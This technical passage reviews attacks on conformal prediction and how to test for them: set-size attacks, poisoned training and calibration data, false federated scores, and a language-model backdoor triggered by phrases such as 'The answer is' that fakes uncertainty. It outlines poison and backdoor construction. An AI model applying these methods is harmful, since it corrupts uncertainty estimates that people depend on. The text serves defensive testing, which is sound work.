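Ordinary PGD uses the same information as OPSA, because the classification loss, log Σₖ exp(fₖ − f_y), also depends only on the gap between each label's score and the true label's. But the loss keeps rising as a single wrong label moves further ahead of the true one, while OPSA's sigmoid levels off. Suppose one perturbation puts one wrong label 5 units ahead of the true label and leaves two others 1 unit behind, and a second perturbation puts all three 1 unit ahead. The loss is 5.0 for the first and 2.2 for the second, so PGD favours the first, where the true label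 ranks second. With T = 1, the OPSA sum is 2.0 for the first and 2.7 for the second, so OPSA favours the second, where the true label ranks last.

### What OPSA added to plain PGD

Bao and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet34 classifiers partly protected by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. The FGSM and PGD models were each trained on the attack they are named after. TRADES and MART refine adversarial training. The L∞ budget was 8/255, α was 0.1, and the CIFAR test images were split into 2,000 for calibration and 8,000 for testing. The table gives average set sizes.

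| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | OPSA, 10 steps | Coverage under OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2.00 | 7.06 | 7.29 | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 32.93 | 38.22 | 39.23 | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 8.81 | 32.05 | 32.30 | 90.3% |
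| CIFAR-100 | MART | 8.65 | 35.17 | 35.38 | 90.5% |

Perturbed inputs make prediction sets much larger. On CIFAR-10, the average set for the FGSM-trained model grew from 2 of the 10 labels to more than 7, and a coverage check would not have detected the problem. On CIFAR-100, sets for the TRADES model grew from about 9 labels to 32.

But plain PGD increased set size nearly as much as OPSA did. Its increase was 96% of OPSA's on the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 model and 98% on the TRADES model. On the FGSM-trained CIFAR-100 model, which is not in the table, set size reached 64.9 labels under PGD and 65.6 under OPSA.

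Even these small gains are probably overstated. On all four CIFAR-10 models in the table, measured coverage was higher under OPSA than under PGD, and higher coverage requires more labels. The gap was widest on the FGSM-trained model, with 88.2% under PGD and 89.6% under OPSA. If each extra point of coverage requires at least as many labels as the average point did, this gap accounts for at least 0.11 labels of OPSA's 0.23-label advantage.

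Bao and colleagues' test of the temperature T on CIFAR-100 supports the same conclusion. On the model they had trained to resist OPSA, the sets held 22.1 labels at T = 0.001, 29.4 at 0.1, 33.3 at 1, and 33.5 at 10 and above. Their main results list 32.1 for the same model at T = 1, so two runs with the same settings differed by 1.2 labels, which is more than OPSA's advantage over PGD in any CIFAR-100 row above. Ten-step PGD reached 33.9 on this model.

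The plateau at high T occurs because each sigmoid is nearly a straight line when T is large. The attack then just raises the average logit relative to the true label's, and increasing T further no longer changes the direction of the gradient. OPSA therefore did best on this model when its objective no longer approximated a count of labels. A tester should try several temperatures, because a very small one can make a size attack much weaker than plain PGD.

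Liu and colleagues had earlier tried a different objective, maximising the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads them over the labels. This attack needs neither the true label nor a threshold. On CIFAR-100 with a standard adversarially trained model, it gave sets of 23.82 labels, compared with 23.79 under 100-step PGD. For the TRADES model, the figures were 27.67 and 27.60. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about one label.

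The attack that lowers accuracy most does not necessarily produce the largest prediction sets. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, reduced the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 24%, compared with 30% under OPSA, but its sets held only 5.8 labels. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than PGD but sets of 14.3 labels instead of 23.8. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once the classifier gets it wrong, which may leave the true label in second place.

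### Both experiments attacked the calibration data

Coverage held in these experiments because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, which loosened the threshold until the sets included the true label for 90% of the attacked images. Under this attack, the FGSM-trained model needs about seven labels per set (7.29) to reach 90% coverage. A system calibrated on clean images would not necessarily return seven labels.

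Liu and colleagues report the largest increase in set size, in tests of classifiers without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the average set grew from 1.03 labels on clean images to nearly all 10 under attack. On CIFAR-100, it grew from 2.39 labels to nearly all 100. This happened with APS and RAPS under 100-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and with RSCP under 20-step PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5.

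Liu and colleagues also attacked the calibration and test images in the same way, which answers the question left open in the section on coverage. Under such a strong attack, an undefended classifier gives the true label almost no probability. The calibration scores are then close to their maximum, so the threshold is too, and the prediction sets include every label. Liu and colleagues say that Gendler and colleagues used this setup, but the latter's figure of 27% coverage came from attacking only the test images.

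With a threshold calibrated on clean data, PGD on an undefended classifier would probably produce small sets that miss the true label, because the attack makes the classifier confident in one wrong answer. So the same attack can produce sets that contain nearly every label or sets that miss the true one, depending on how the defender calibrated. Liu and colleagues list their calibration as a limitation because it assumes the defender knows the attack in advance.

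Attacked calibration is still informative for a defender who plans to calibrate that way, because it measures what the restored coverage costs. For a standard adversarially trained model on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 classes, Liu and colleagues give the average set size at several PGD budgets:

| L∞ budget | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.6% | 13.9 |
| 4/255 | 92.7% | 21.9 |
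| 8/255 | 91.4% | 43.2 |
| 12/255 | 89.7% | 78.8 |
| 16/255 | 90.2% | 136.9 |

Coverage stays close to its target or above it throughout, while the sets grow tenfold.

### OPSA against a threshold fixed on clean data

Most deployed systems calibrate once, on clean data. A worked example from Bao and colleagues shows why OPSA may behave differently on such systems. Their toy model takes a single number x and gives logits for four labels, called A to D here. The true label is A, x starts at 2, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.5. OPSA raises x to 2.5.

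| x | A (true) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 |

Bao and colleagues describe the set as growing from {A, B} to {A, B, C}. But A and C are tied before the attack, so no threshold includes A and leaves out C. What happens at a fixed threshold depends on where it lies:

- At 2.0, the set is {A, B, C} before and after the attack.
- At 2.8, it shrinks from {A, B, C} to {B, C}, and the true label is gone.
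- At 3.1, it grows from {B} to {B, C}, but the true label was never in it.

With a fixed threshold, the set cannot both grow and still contain A. For both to happen, the threshold must fall along with A's logit, as it does when calibration uses attacked inputs.

Against a clean threshold, OPSA may therefore act mainly as a coverage attack. Its objective improves when the true label's logit falls relative to the others, and nothing in it keeps that logit above τ. Raising all the logits together can enlarge the set by lifting more of them past a fixed τ, but this doesn't change the OPSA objective, which depends only on the differences between logits. These conclusions are inferences from the formula, since Bao and colleagues did not test OPSA against a clean threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues and Gendler and colleagues both found that PGD greatly reduced coverage when they calibrated on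 clean images, which partly supports these inferences.

The score also affects how much an attack can enlarge a set, because HPS caps set size and APS doesn't. If calibration on clean data puts the HPS probability threshold above .50, an attacker can empty a set or replace its label but can't add a second one.

Qian and Xing come closest to testing a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using FGSM attacks at one budget, then varied the budget at test time. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 results for a vision transformer. The last column gives the average number of wrong labels per set, which is the average set size minus coverage.

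| Training | Calibration budget | Test budget | Coverage | Average size | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 8/255 | 2/255 | 93.0% | 7.97 | 7.04 |
| Clean images | 8/255 | 14/255 | 85.2% | 7.91 | 7.06 |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 16/255 | 10/255 | 91.5% | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 16/255 | 22/255 | 88.6% | 3.67 | 2.79 |

The stronger attack removed true labels from the sets of the model trained on clean images and added almost no wrong ones, but those sets were already nearly full and had little room to grow. With the adversarially trained model, it lowered coverage by three points and added 0.83 wrong labels per set. So sets can grow under a fixed threshold even when the attack isn't designed to enlarge them. Both thresholds were calibrated on attacked images, so neither result shows what happens with clean calibration.

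The small advantage of OPSA and the entropy attack over PGD may also change when the threshold τ is calibrated on clean data. When the calibration data are attacked too, anything that lowers the true label's rank makes the sets larger, and PGD already does that well. A fixed τ removes this effect, so an attack has to push wrong labels past τ to enlarge the sets. An objective designed for that could have a much larger advantage over PGD.

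### Running a size test

For a system calibrated on clean data, the test keeps the fixed threshold of the coverage test and changes the search.

1. Build the set for each clean test input and record its labels.
2. Search for the largest set by raising the soft set size at the actual threshold. Use several temperatures and random starts, and keep the largest real count from any step.
3. Repeat the search, but discard any perturbation that removes the true label. This gives the largest set that a coverage check would miss.
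4. Search for the smallest non-empty set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several budgets.

Step 2 uses the real threshold, even if an attacker wouldn't know it, because the tester is looking for the worst case. For APS, the tester has to apply the sigmoid to the distance between each label's APS score and q, because comparing a label's logit with one fixed value doesn't determine whether the label enters the set.

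The largest set a search finds gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Where a certificate is available, the conservative and restrictive sets from *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* give upper limits.

If prediction sets shrink as an attack gets stronger, testers should check why. Qian and Xing trained one model with FGSM at 12/255 and calibrated it at 8/255. As the test budget rose from 2/255 to 14/255, coverage rose from 70.7% to 92.0% and the average set shrank from 1.21 labels to 1.11. If the inputs had really become harder to classify, coverage should have fallen and the sets should have grown. The attacker computes the perturbation from the true label, so the model has probably learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Testers should therefore use multi-step attacks, not only the attack the defender used in training.

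Including a size attack in a test adds little computing time. On CIFAR-100 images with the FGSM-trained model, Bao and colleagues measured 20 seconds for ten-step PGD, 26 seconds for the size attack OPSA and 1,596 seconds for AutoAttack.

### Shrinking attacks

An attacker can create false confidence by lowering the soft set size instead of raising it. But minimising it can leave an empty set, which a user would notice. An attacker who wants a convincing single-label set does better to raise one label's probability until all the others fall below the threshold.

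Ledda and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on classifiers that average many predictions, either from several networks or from one network with parts switched off at random. Such a classifier measures its uncertainty by how much the predictions vary. They describe three ways to lower it:

- The minimum variance attack reduces the variation between the predictions directly.
- The auto-target attack pulls the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.
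- The stabilizing attack pulls it towards the most likely class, right or wrong.

In experiments, attacks aimed only at uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also had to change the answer. The auto-target attack is less effective because it has to move the prediction from the right class to a wrong one. Uncertainty first rises as the two classes compete and falls only once the wrong class is clearly ahead, so with a small budget the attack may stop halfway and leave uncertainty higher than before. The stabilizing attack avoids this because it strengthens whichever class already leads.

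A stabilizing attack can also shrink a prediction set. Suppose the set includes every label with a probability of at least .40, and an image has .45 for a wrong label, .42 for the true one and .13 for a third. The set contains the first two. If the attack changes the probabilities to .70, .20 and .10, only the wrong label remains. Accuracy would not change, because the classifier gave the same wrong answer before and after the attack. If the true label had been in the lead, the attack would have left a set containing only that label.

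If such an attack reduced every set to the classifier's top label without changing that label, coverage would equal accuracy on clean images. For the TRADES model on CIFAR-10, that accuracy was 77.8%, so sets would shrink from an average of 1.51 labels to 1 and coverage would fall by about 12 points. This rough estimate assumes that the attack succeeds on every image, which no experiment has shown.

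The evidence that attacks can shrink prediction sets is indirect. Ledda and colleagues attacked other measures of uncertainty. Hu and Su's language-model experiments are closer to a direct test, since peer pressure left some sets with only one answer, which was wrong. But they designed the inserted messages to make the model agree with a wrong answer, and did not search for the smallest set.

### What to report

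A size result is hard to interpret without the matching coverage, and both depend on the calibration data. A useful report therefore gives, for clean and for attacked inputs:

- whether the tester calibrated on clean or attacked data, and with which attack;
- coverage and average set size at the same threshold;
- the average number of wrong labels;
- the shares of empty, single-label and full sets;
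- coverage within each group of set sizes.

The distribution matters because very different systems can have the same average set size. With ten classes, an average of 1.9 labels could mean that nearly every set has two labels, or that 90% of the sets have one label and the other 10% contain all ten. An attacker who expanded one set in ten to include every label would barely affect most users, but the affected users would learn nothing from their sets.

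Grouping by size shows whether a small set deserves the trust that users place in it. Suppose a system returns 600 single-label sets, of which 84% contain the true label, and 400 sets of five labels, of which 99% do. Overall coverage is exactly 90%. Size-stratified coverage violation, or SSCV, summarises such differences in one number:

SSCV = the largest value of | coverage in a size group − (1 − α) |.

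The gaps here are 6 and 9 percentage points, so SSCV is .09. For the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 model, Bao and colleagues measured an SSCV of .04 on clean images, .02 under ten-step PGD and .09 under OPSA. Overall coverage under OPSA was 89.6%, but coverage in at least one size group was about nine points from 90%.

SSCV measures the size of the coverage gap but not its direction. A value of .09 could mean 81% coverage or 99%, and only the lower figure is dangerous. In the example, the value comes from the five-label sets, which cover too often, so it doesn't reflect the shortfall among the single-label sets.

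SSCV can also depend on very few inputs. On mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the PGD-trained model had an SSCV of .90 on clean images. With a 90% target, this means that some size group had no coverage. That group must have been small, because overall coverage was still 90.3%. Even when true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage of a group of 25 sets has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points from chance alone.

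A tester should therefore choose the size groups before looking at the results, then report each group's coverage, with its sign, and the number of inputs in the group. If a system acts without a person whenever a set has one label, the tester should report the single-label group separately. In the example, such a system would be wrong in 16% of the cases it handled alone.

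## Testing for poisoned training and calibration data

If an attacker poisons only the training data, the coverage theorem still applies, because the defender uses the same trained model on clean calibration examples and clean test inputs. But the poison can change the scores, which changes the threshold q and the contents of every prediction set, so sets can grow or shrink while coverage stays at its target level.

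Tampering with the calibration data is different because it changes q directly. This can break coverage, which a coverage test on trusted data can reveal.

### How to build a poison that changes set size

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the victim's training data or weights and can't change the test inputs. The attacker can add a limited number of altered examples to data that the developer will collect, and can train a stand-in model on similar data. The attacker chooses target inputs in advance and tries to change the size of their prediction sets. To avoid notice, the attacker also tries to keep the targets' predicted labels correct and their true labels in the sets.

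The attacker faces an optimisation problem with two levels. On the outer level, the attacker looks for the poisoned examples that change the target prediction sets most. On the inner level, the victim trains on the clean and poisoned data together, which determines the weights and therefore the sets. The attacker would have to retrain a network to measure the effect of each small change to the poison.

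Neither set size nor the quantile that sets q has a useful gradient, so Li and colleagues compare a label's score with each calibration score and add up the amounts by which it exceeds them. In the nine-score example, where q is .60, suppose the attacker wants to add a label with score .70 to a set. The nine excesses add up to 3.88. If a change to the poison lowers the label's score to .65, the label is still outside the set, but the sum drops to 3.43, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. A second term in the objective penalises any wrong label that comes too close to overtaking the true one.

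To avoid retraining, Li and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if some training examples changed. In the simpler version, replacing the original examples with poisoned ones moves the weights by about

−τ · ( sum of loss gradients on the poisoned examples − sum of loss gradients on the originals ),

where τ is a small step size. The attacker computes the gradients on the stand-in model and adjusts the poison until this movement points in the direction that changes the target sets as intended.

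A second-order version also uses the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, with 2% of the training data poisoned, it shrank HPS target sets by 48%, compared with 46% for the simpler version, but took 369 minutes instead of 19. MetaPoison, an earlier optimisation method, took 495 minutes and shrank them by 38%.

The victim's network will start from different random weights, so a poison tuned to one model may fail on another. Li and colleagues therefore tune the poison against the nearby weights on which it works worst. This improved the reduction by only one or two percentage points at small poison budgets.

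### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Li and colleagues limited the perturbation of each poisoned image to 16/255 and set a coverage target of 90%. They trained eight new victim models on each poisoned dataset and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the fraction by which target sets shrank at a 2% poison budget, with and without three existing poisoning defences.

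| Score or method | No defence | MaxUp | Adversarial poisoning | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| APS | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| RAPS | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| RSCP | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The HPS reduction of 0.46 is close to the maximum of 0.5. Clean target sets held 2.0 labels on average, and they can't shrink below one because they must keep the predicted label. The attack left 1.08 labels. The RAPS sets started at about 2.84 labels, so their maximum reduction is near 0.65, and the attack left about 1.3. The reduction is therefore larger for RAPS, even though the attack came closer to its limit with HPS.

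Li and colleagues checked for side effects with HPS. Coverage stayed similar to the clean model's, and most predicted labels did not change. Because the attack keeps the targets' predictions correct, it mostly removed wrong labels from their prediction sets. The experiment shows that a poisoner can control the reported uncertainty. The harm would come from using this control on inputs that the model gets wrong, where the removed label may be the true one.

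Poisoning with random noise also shrank the sets, by up to about 0.3 with HPS and RAPS. Random noise contains no information about the targets, so some of this reduction probably comes from retraining. Targets picked because one model gave them large sets will tend to get smaller sets from another model. Retraining several times on unmodified data would measure this effect, and without that control the 0.46 probably overstates the attack's effect.

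The same problem affects Li and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences are ineffective. Adversarial poisoning, which trains the model on deliberately poisoned data, halved the reduction for RSCP and lowered it to 0.28 for APS. MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image, lowered it to 0.34 for HPS. These values are close to what random noise achieved without any defence, so little of the targeted effect may have remained. EPIC, which removes suspicious examples during training, had less effect for RSCP. The reduction for RAPS stayed at 0.41 or more under all three defences, which is the best evidence that the defences fall short.

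Li and colleagues tested the enlarging attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With both HPS and APS, the attack made target sets grow far more than random noise did. Sets have much more room to grow than to shrink, since a set of two labels can lose only half its size but could grow a hundredfold.

### Do robust conformal methods help?

Li and colleagues argue that conformal methods designed to keep coverage under test-time attacks can't counter their poison. They tested one such method, RSCP, and its sets shrank by 0.49 without a poisoning defence. This fits the theory, because RSCP limits how far a perturbed test input can move a given model's scores, whereas here the test inputs are clean and the model has changed.

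The same reasoning applies to CAS, VRCP and RCP1, whose certificates also start from a finished model, so a poisoned model would satisfy all of them. However, we can't infer from the RSCP result how much these methods' sets would shrink, because they process scores differently. The reasoning also doesn't apply to methods that protect the training stage. For example, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) presents a method designed to limit the effect of each training and calibration example on a set.

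Poisoned training data generally doesn't affect coverage, but it can in full conformal prediction. This older method uses the same labelled examples to train the model and to supply the comparison scores, so altered training examples are no longer exchangeable with clean test inputs. Li and colleagues note that a coverage check might expose the attack. Their workaround is to attack through a pre-trained model that the victim later fine-tunes.

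### A backdoor in a language model's uncertainty

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built one that makes a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions look uncertain. The attacker fine-tunes a clean pre-trained model on 2,000 questions, half of which contain the trigger. The training objective pushes the answer probabilities towards an even spread on questions with the trigger, keeping the original answer slightly more probable than the others, and preserves the normal answers on the rest.

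The three kinds of trigger were a short inserted string, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style. The target models were Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. An attack on a question counted as successful if uncertainty rose, and the reported success rate was the lower of the rates for entropy and conformal set size. This rate was 100% for the three smaller models with every trigger, and between 93.6% and 97.2% for Yi-34B. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the fine-tuning, the rate stayed above 93% for three models but fell to 57.2% for Mistral.

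The backdoor did enlarge conformal sets, but the success rate doesn't show by how much. A set that grew from two labels to three counts the same as one that grew from one label to six. Spreading probability evenly across the options doesn't always enlarge a set. With six options at about .17 each, an HPS system that requires a probability of .40 would return an empty set. The sets can only have grown if the threshold was loose or the system used a score like APS.

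The answers also changed more than intended. With the inserted string, Mistral's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.4%, and Qwen2's from 60.0% to 53.2%. The other two triggers hardly affected accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences on Mistral. Fine-tuning on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Deleting words that make the text improbable left it at 98%, and removing the 20% of weights closest to zero left it at 76.8%.

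Coverage is not guaranteed on triggered questions, because they are not exchangeable with clean calibration questions. The guarantee still holds for questions without the trigger, so ordinary coverage checks would not reveal the problem. Zeng and colleagues did not report coverage on triggered questions.

These models are now two years old, and the success rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The closest later test is the 2026 study by Hu and Su, but their attacker changes the messages a model reads, not its weights. The study is evidence that newer conformal systems are still sensitive to the prompt, but it doesn't show that this backdoor still works.

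### Tampered calibration data

The nine-score example in section one gives a threshold of .60 at α = 0.1. The table shows what happens when an attacker alters, adds or deletes calibration examples. Coverage is the average over clean test inputs.

| Tampering | q | Probability a label needs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | .60 | .40 | 90% |
| change .60 to .05 | .45 | .55 | 80% |
| change .60 and .45 to .05 | .35 | .65 | 70% |
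| change .05 to .95 | .95 | .05 | at least 90% |
| add an example with score .05 | .60 | .40 | at least 90% |
| add an example with score .95 | .95 | .05 | at least 90% |
| delete any one example | infinite | none | 100% |

Adding a high score moves the threshold much more than adding a low one. With α = 0.1, each added example raises the required rank by about 0.9. A high score leaves the original scores in their positions, so the threshold rises by about 0.9 of a rank among them. A low score moves each original score up one position, so the threshold falls by only about 0.1 of a rank. Deleting an example does so much damage here only because nine is the smallest number of calibration examples that gives a finite threshold.

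In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, flipping one calibration label reduced coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and flipping two reduced it to 85.9%. They describe calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples. In sets of that size, moving the threshold by one rank changes coverage by at most one percentage point, so this experiment may have used fewer examples.

The repair considers every clean calibration set that could have produced the observed one with at most k changes, and uses the loosest threshold among them. A standard solver finds this threshold in a few minutes. Coverage under attack returned to 90%, and the average prediction set on clean data grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 when allowing for one flipped label and 1.62 for two. Allowing for altered images can enlarge the sets much more. They averaged 7.32 of the ten labels when the repair allowed for an L2 change of up to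 0.25 in every calibration image.

This repair only loosens the threshold, so if an attacker raises the calibration scores to enlarge the prediction sets, the repair enlarges them further.

Poisoned examples can end up in the calibration set as well as the training set. If a developer randomly splits one pool of data into the two sets and 2% of the pool is poisoned, about 2% of the calibration set will be poisoned too. In a calibration set of 1,000 examples, about 20 would be poisoned, and those examples could lower coverage by at most about two percentage points.

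### False scores from other hospitals

With federated conformal prediction, several hospitals can calibrate a shared model without sharing patient data. Each hospital scores its own calibration examples and sends a summary of the scores to a server, which computes the threshold q. A dishonest hospital can report false scores without altering any data. Computer scientists call participants who may report anything "Byzantine".

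The damage is easy to calculate. If a share m of all reported scores is false and as low as possible, coverage falls to

(1 − α − m) / (1 − m).

With a 90% target, this gives coverage of 87.5% when a fifth of the scores are false and 83.3% when two fifths are. If the false scores are as high as possible, q reaches its maximum once m exceeds α, so falsifying a little over 10% of the scores puts every label in every set.

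*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests both attacks, and a third that adds random noise to the scores, with 40% malicious participants. It compares the ordinary method, FCP, with its own defence, Rob-FCP. The table gives coverage and average set size. SHHS is a sleep study with six classes.

| Dataset | False scores | FCP | Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
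| CIFAR-10 | low | 82.9%, 1.76 labels | 89.7%, 2.32 labels |
| CIFAR-10 | high | 100%, 10 labels | 89.2%, 2.35 labels |
| CIFAR-10 | noisy | 97.0%, 3.86 labels | 92.1%, 2.62 labels |
| SHHS | low | 83.5%, 1.10 labels | 90.1%, 1.37 labels |
| SHHS | high | 100%, 6 labels | 90.1%, 1.37 labels |
| SHHS | noisy | 93.7%, 1.61 labels | 90.0%, 1.36 labels |

The FCP results match the formula. Low scores brought coverage close to 83.3%, and high scores filled every set.

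Rob-FCP looks for participants whose scores differ from everyone else's:

1. Each participant sends a histogram of its calibration scores.
2. The server measures the distance between every pair of histograms.
3. For each participant, the server averages the distances to its nearest neighbours, using one fewer neighbour than there are honest participants.
4. The server keeps the participants with the lowest averages, as many as there are honest ones, and computes q from their histograms.

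Honest participants must outnumber malicious ones. If the server doesn't know how many are malicious, a second procedure estimates the number from how tightly the histograms cluster. A malicious participant can avoid detection by sending a histogram that resembles the honest ones, but then it can't move q very far.

Kang and colleagues also prove lower and upper limits on coverage, which is unusual and useful because an upper limit rules out some of the full sets that an attacker might cause. But the limits can be too loose to help. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 calibration examples each, four are malicious, and the histograms have ten bins. At 90% confidence, the proof's allowance for sampling error is about 12, but an allowance of 0.9 is enough to reduce the lower limit to zero. Kang and colleagues describe their limits as tight on Tiny-ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with this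 calculation. Defenders can check whether the limits are tight enough to rely on by putting their own numbers into the formula.

Papers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. Kang and colleagues call the attack that lowers coverage a coverage attack and the one that enlarges the prediction sets an efficiency attack. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) reverses these names. When comparing papers, it is safer to record whether the false nonconformity scores were high or low.

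### Checks for each kind of tampering

| Tampering | Coverage on trusted clean data | More useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | on target | compare the sets of models trained on separate sources |
| Backdoor in a pre-trained model | on target | compare with the original model on reworded prompts |
| Calibration scores lowered | too low | relabel a sample of low-scoring examples |
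| Calibration scores raised | too high | relabel the highest-scoring examples |
| False scores from a participant | too low or too high | compare score histograms between participants |

Average set size hides targeted changes, so a tester looking for training poison has to compare the sets for individual inputs, especially those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The tester can train models on data from separate sources, calibrate each on trusted data, and look for inputs whose sets are much smaller or larger under one model than under the others. Ordinary retraining also changes sets, as the random-noise results suggest, so the tester needs several models per source to measure normal variation.

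Some detectors use conformal prediction itself to look for poison. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) relies on two valid prediction sets usually sharing a label. If each set misses the true label at most 5% of the time, they can be disjoint at most 10% of the time. A trigger attack that replaces the model's answer with the attacker's makes the sets disjoint. But the poison by Li and colleagues turns {cat, dog} into {cat}, and those sets still overlap, so this detector would probably miss it.

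*RPP* (2026) instead uses a small clean calibration set to flag individual backdoored examples. Against BadNets, a standard backdoor attack, it caught almost as many poisoned examples with 100 clean examples as with 1,000. This makes the method practical for a defender with little trusted data, but success against such backdoors doesn't show that it would detect poisoning aimed at set size.

For a language model, the tester can run the same questions through the fine-tuned model and the original release, and compare the prediction sets. The difference appears only if a question contains the trigger, so the tester should vary the wording, the style and the text around the final answer prompt. These variations could reveal a trigger that is a common phrase, such as "The answer is", but would probably miss a secret string.

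A coverage test on trusted data detects large changes to the calibration set but misses small ones. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 trusted test inputs, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Lowering q by 20 ranks reduces coverage by about two points, which could be chance variation. Lowering it by 40 ranks reduces coverage by four points, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Even with unlimited test inputs, the standard deviation would be about 0.95 points, because the random draw of calibration examples accounts for about half of the variance.

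Relabelling can find smaller changes. To raise q, an attacker has to place false scores among the highest 100 of the 1,000, so an expert who relabels those 100 examples will find any flipped labels among them. To lower q, the attacker turns high scores into low ones, which are then among the other 900. If the attacker has flipped 20 labels to do this, a random sample of 100 from those 900 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If the attacker changed the images instead, the labels may look right, and the defender has to compare the image files with trusted copies.

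## Protecting set size

A defender can train the classifier so that its prediction sets stay small under attack, or build the system so that an attacker can provably add only certain labels. The training methods AT-UR and OPSA-AT have reduced set size in experiments with perturbed test inputs, but neither guarantees a useful limit. Reliable prediction sets do guarantee one, but only against poisoned training and calibration data.

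### Better accuracy can mean larger sets

Adversarial training is the usual starting point. Qian and Xing found that it made sets much smaller under attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet. They also offer a proof, but it has a mistake. With K classes, they bound the average number of wrong labels in the set by (K − 1)(1 − t)^(K−2), where t is the probability a label needs to enter the set divided by the total probability of all the wrong labels. This bound rises as t falls. With ten classes, it is 1.5 labels at t = .2 and 3.9 at t = .1. Yet they argue that adversarial training lowers the bound by lowering t. The case for adversarial training therefore rests on the experiments.

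Refinements to adversarial training that improve accuracy can make the sets larger. TRADES penalises the model for giving different predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image, and MART puts more weight on images the model misclassifies. Liu and colleagues compared both with standard adversarial training. The table gives average set size, with accuracy in brackets. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

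| Attack | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | standard | 3.10 (50%) | 23.8 (28%) | 43.2 (48%) | 37.4 (26%) |
| PGD, 100 steps | TRADES | 3.31 (53%) | 27.6 (32%) | 44.8 (47%) | 52.2 (28%) |
| AutoAttack | standard | 2.54 (48%) | 14.3 (25%) | 23.7 (43%) | 17.8 (23%) |
| AutoAttack | TRADES | 2.49 (51%) | 12.2 (26%) | 22.8 (44%) | 22.3 (22%) |
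| AutoAttack | MART | 3.07 (49%) | 15.3 (27%) | 28.9 (45%) | 25.0 (24%) |

Under AutoAttack, MART had higher accuracy and larger sets than standard training on all four datasets. Its coverage was also slightly higher, which explains a small part of the difference in set size. TRADES enlarged the sets on every dataset under PGD but only on CUB-200 under AutoAttack. It also enlarged them on clean images, from 6.2 to 8.2 labels on CIFAR-100.

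Accuracy depends only on whether the true label ranks first. Set size also depends on how far down the true label ranks when the model is wrong, and on how the model spreads probability over the other labels. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with TRADES and MART spread this probability more evenly than models trained with standard training.

The ranking of methods can change between experiments, so defenders should measure set size on their own models. On CIFAR-100, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* reports smaller sets for TRADES than for PGD training. But its PGD-trained model was a weak baseline, classifying only 24% of clean images correctly, compared with 69% for Liu and colleagues' standard model.

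### AT-UR: penalising uncertainty

Liu and colleagues' method, uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR), makes one or both of two changes to the training loss. The first adds a penalty on the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

loss = −log p_y + 0.3 · H(p), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

Suppose the true label has a probability of .70 and the other three labels have either .10 each or .28, .01 and .01. The ordinary loss is the same in both cases, but the entropy is .94 in the first and .70 in the second, so the penalty is lower in the second. With APS and a threshold of .95, the first prediction gives a set of three labels and the second a set of one.

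The penalty also rewards confidence in a wrong label. If the true label is the one with probability .28, its APS score is .98. If this happens often, calibration raises the threshold and the sets grow. On clean CIFAR-100 images, adding the penalty to TRADES increased the average set size from 8.2 labels to 10.0.

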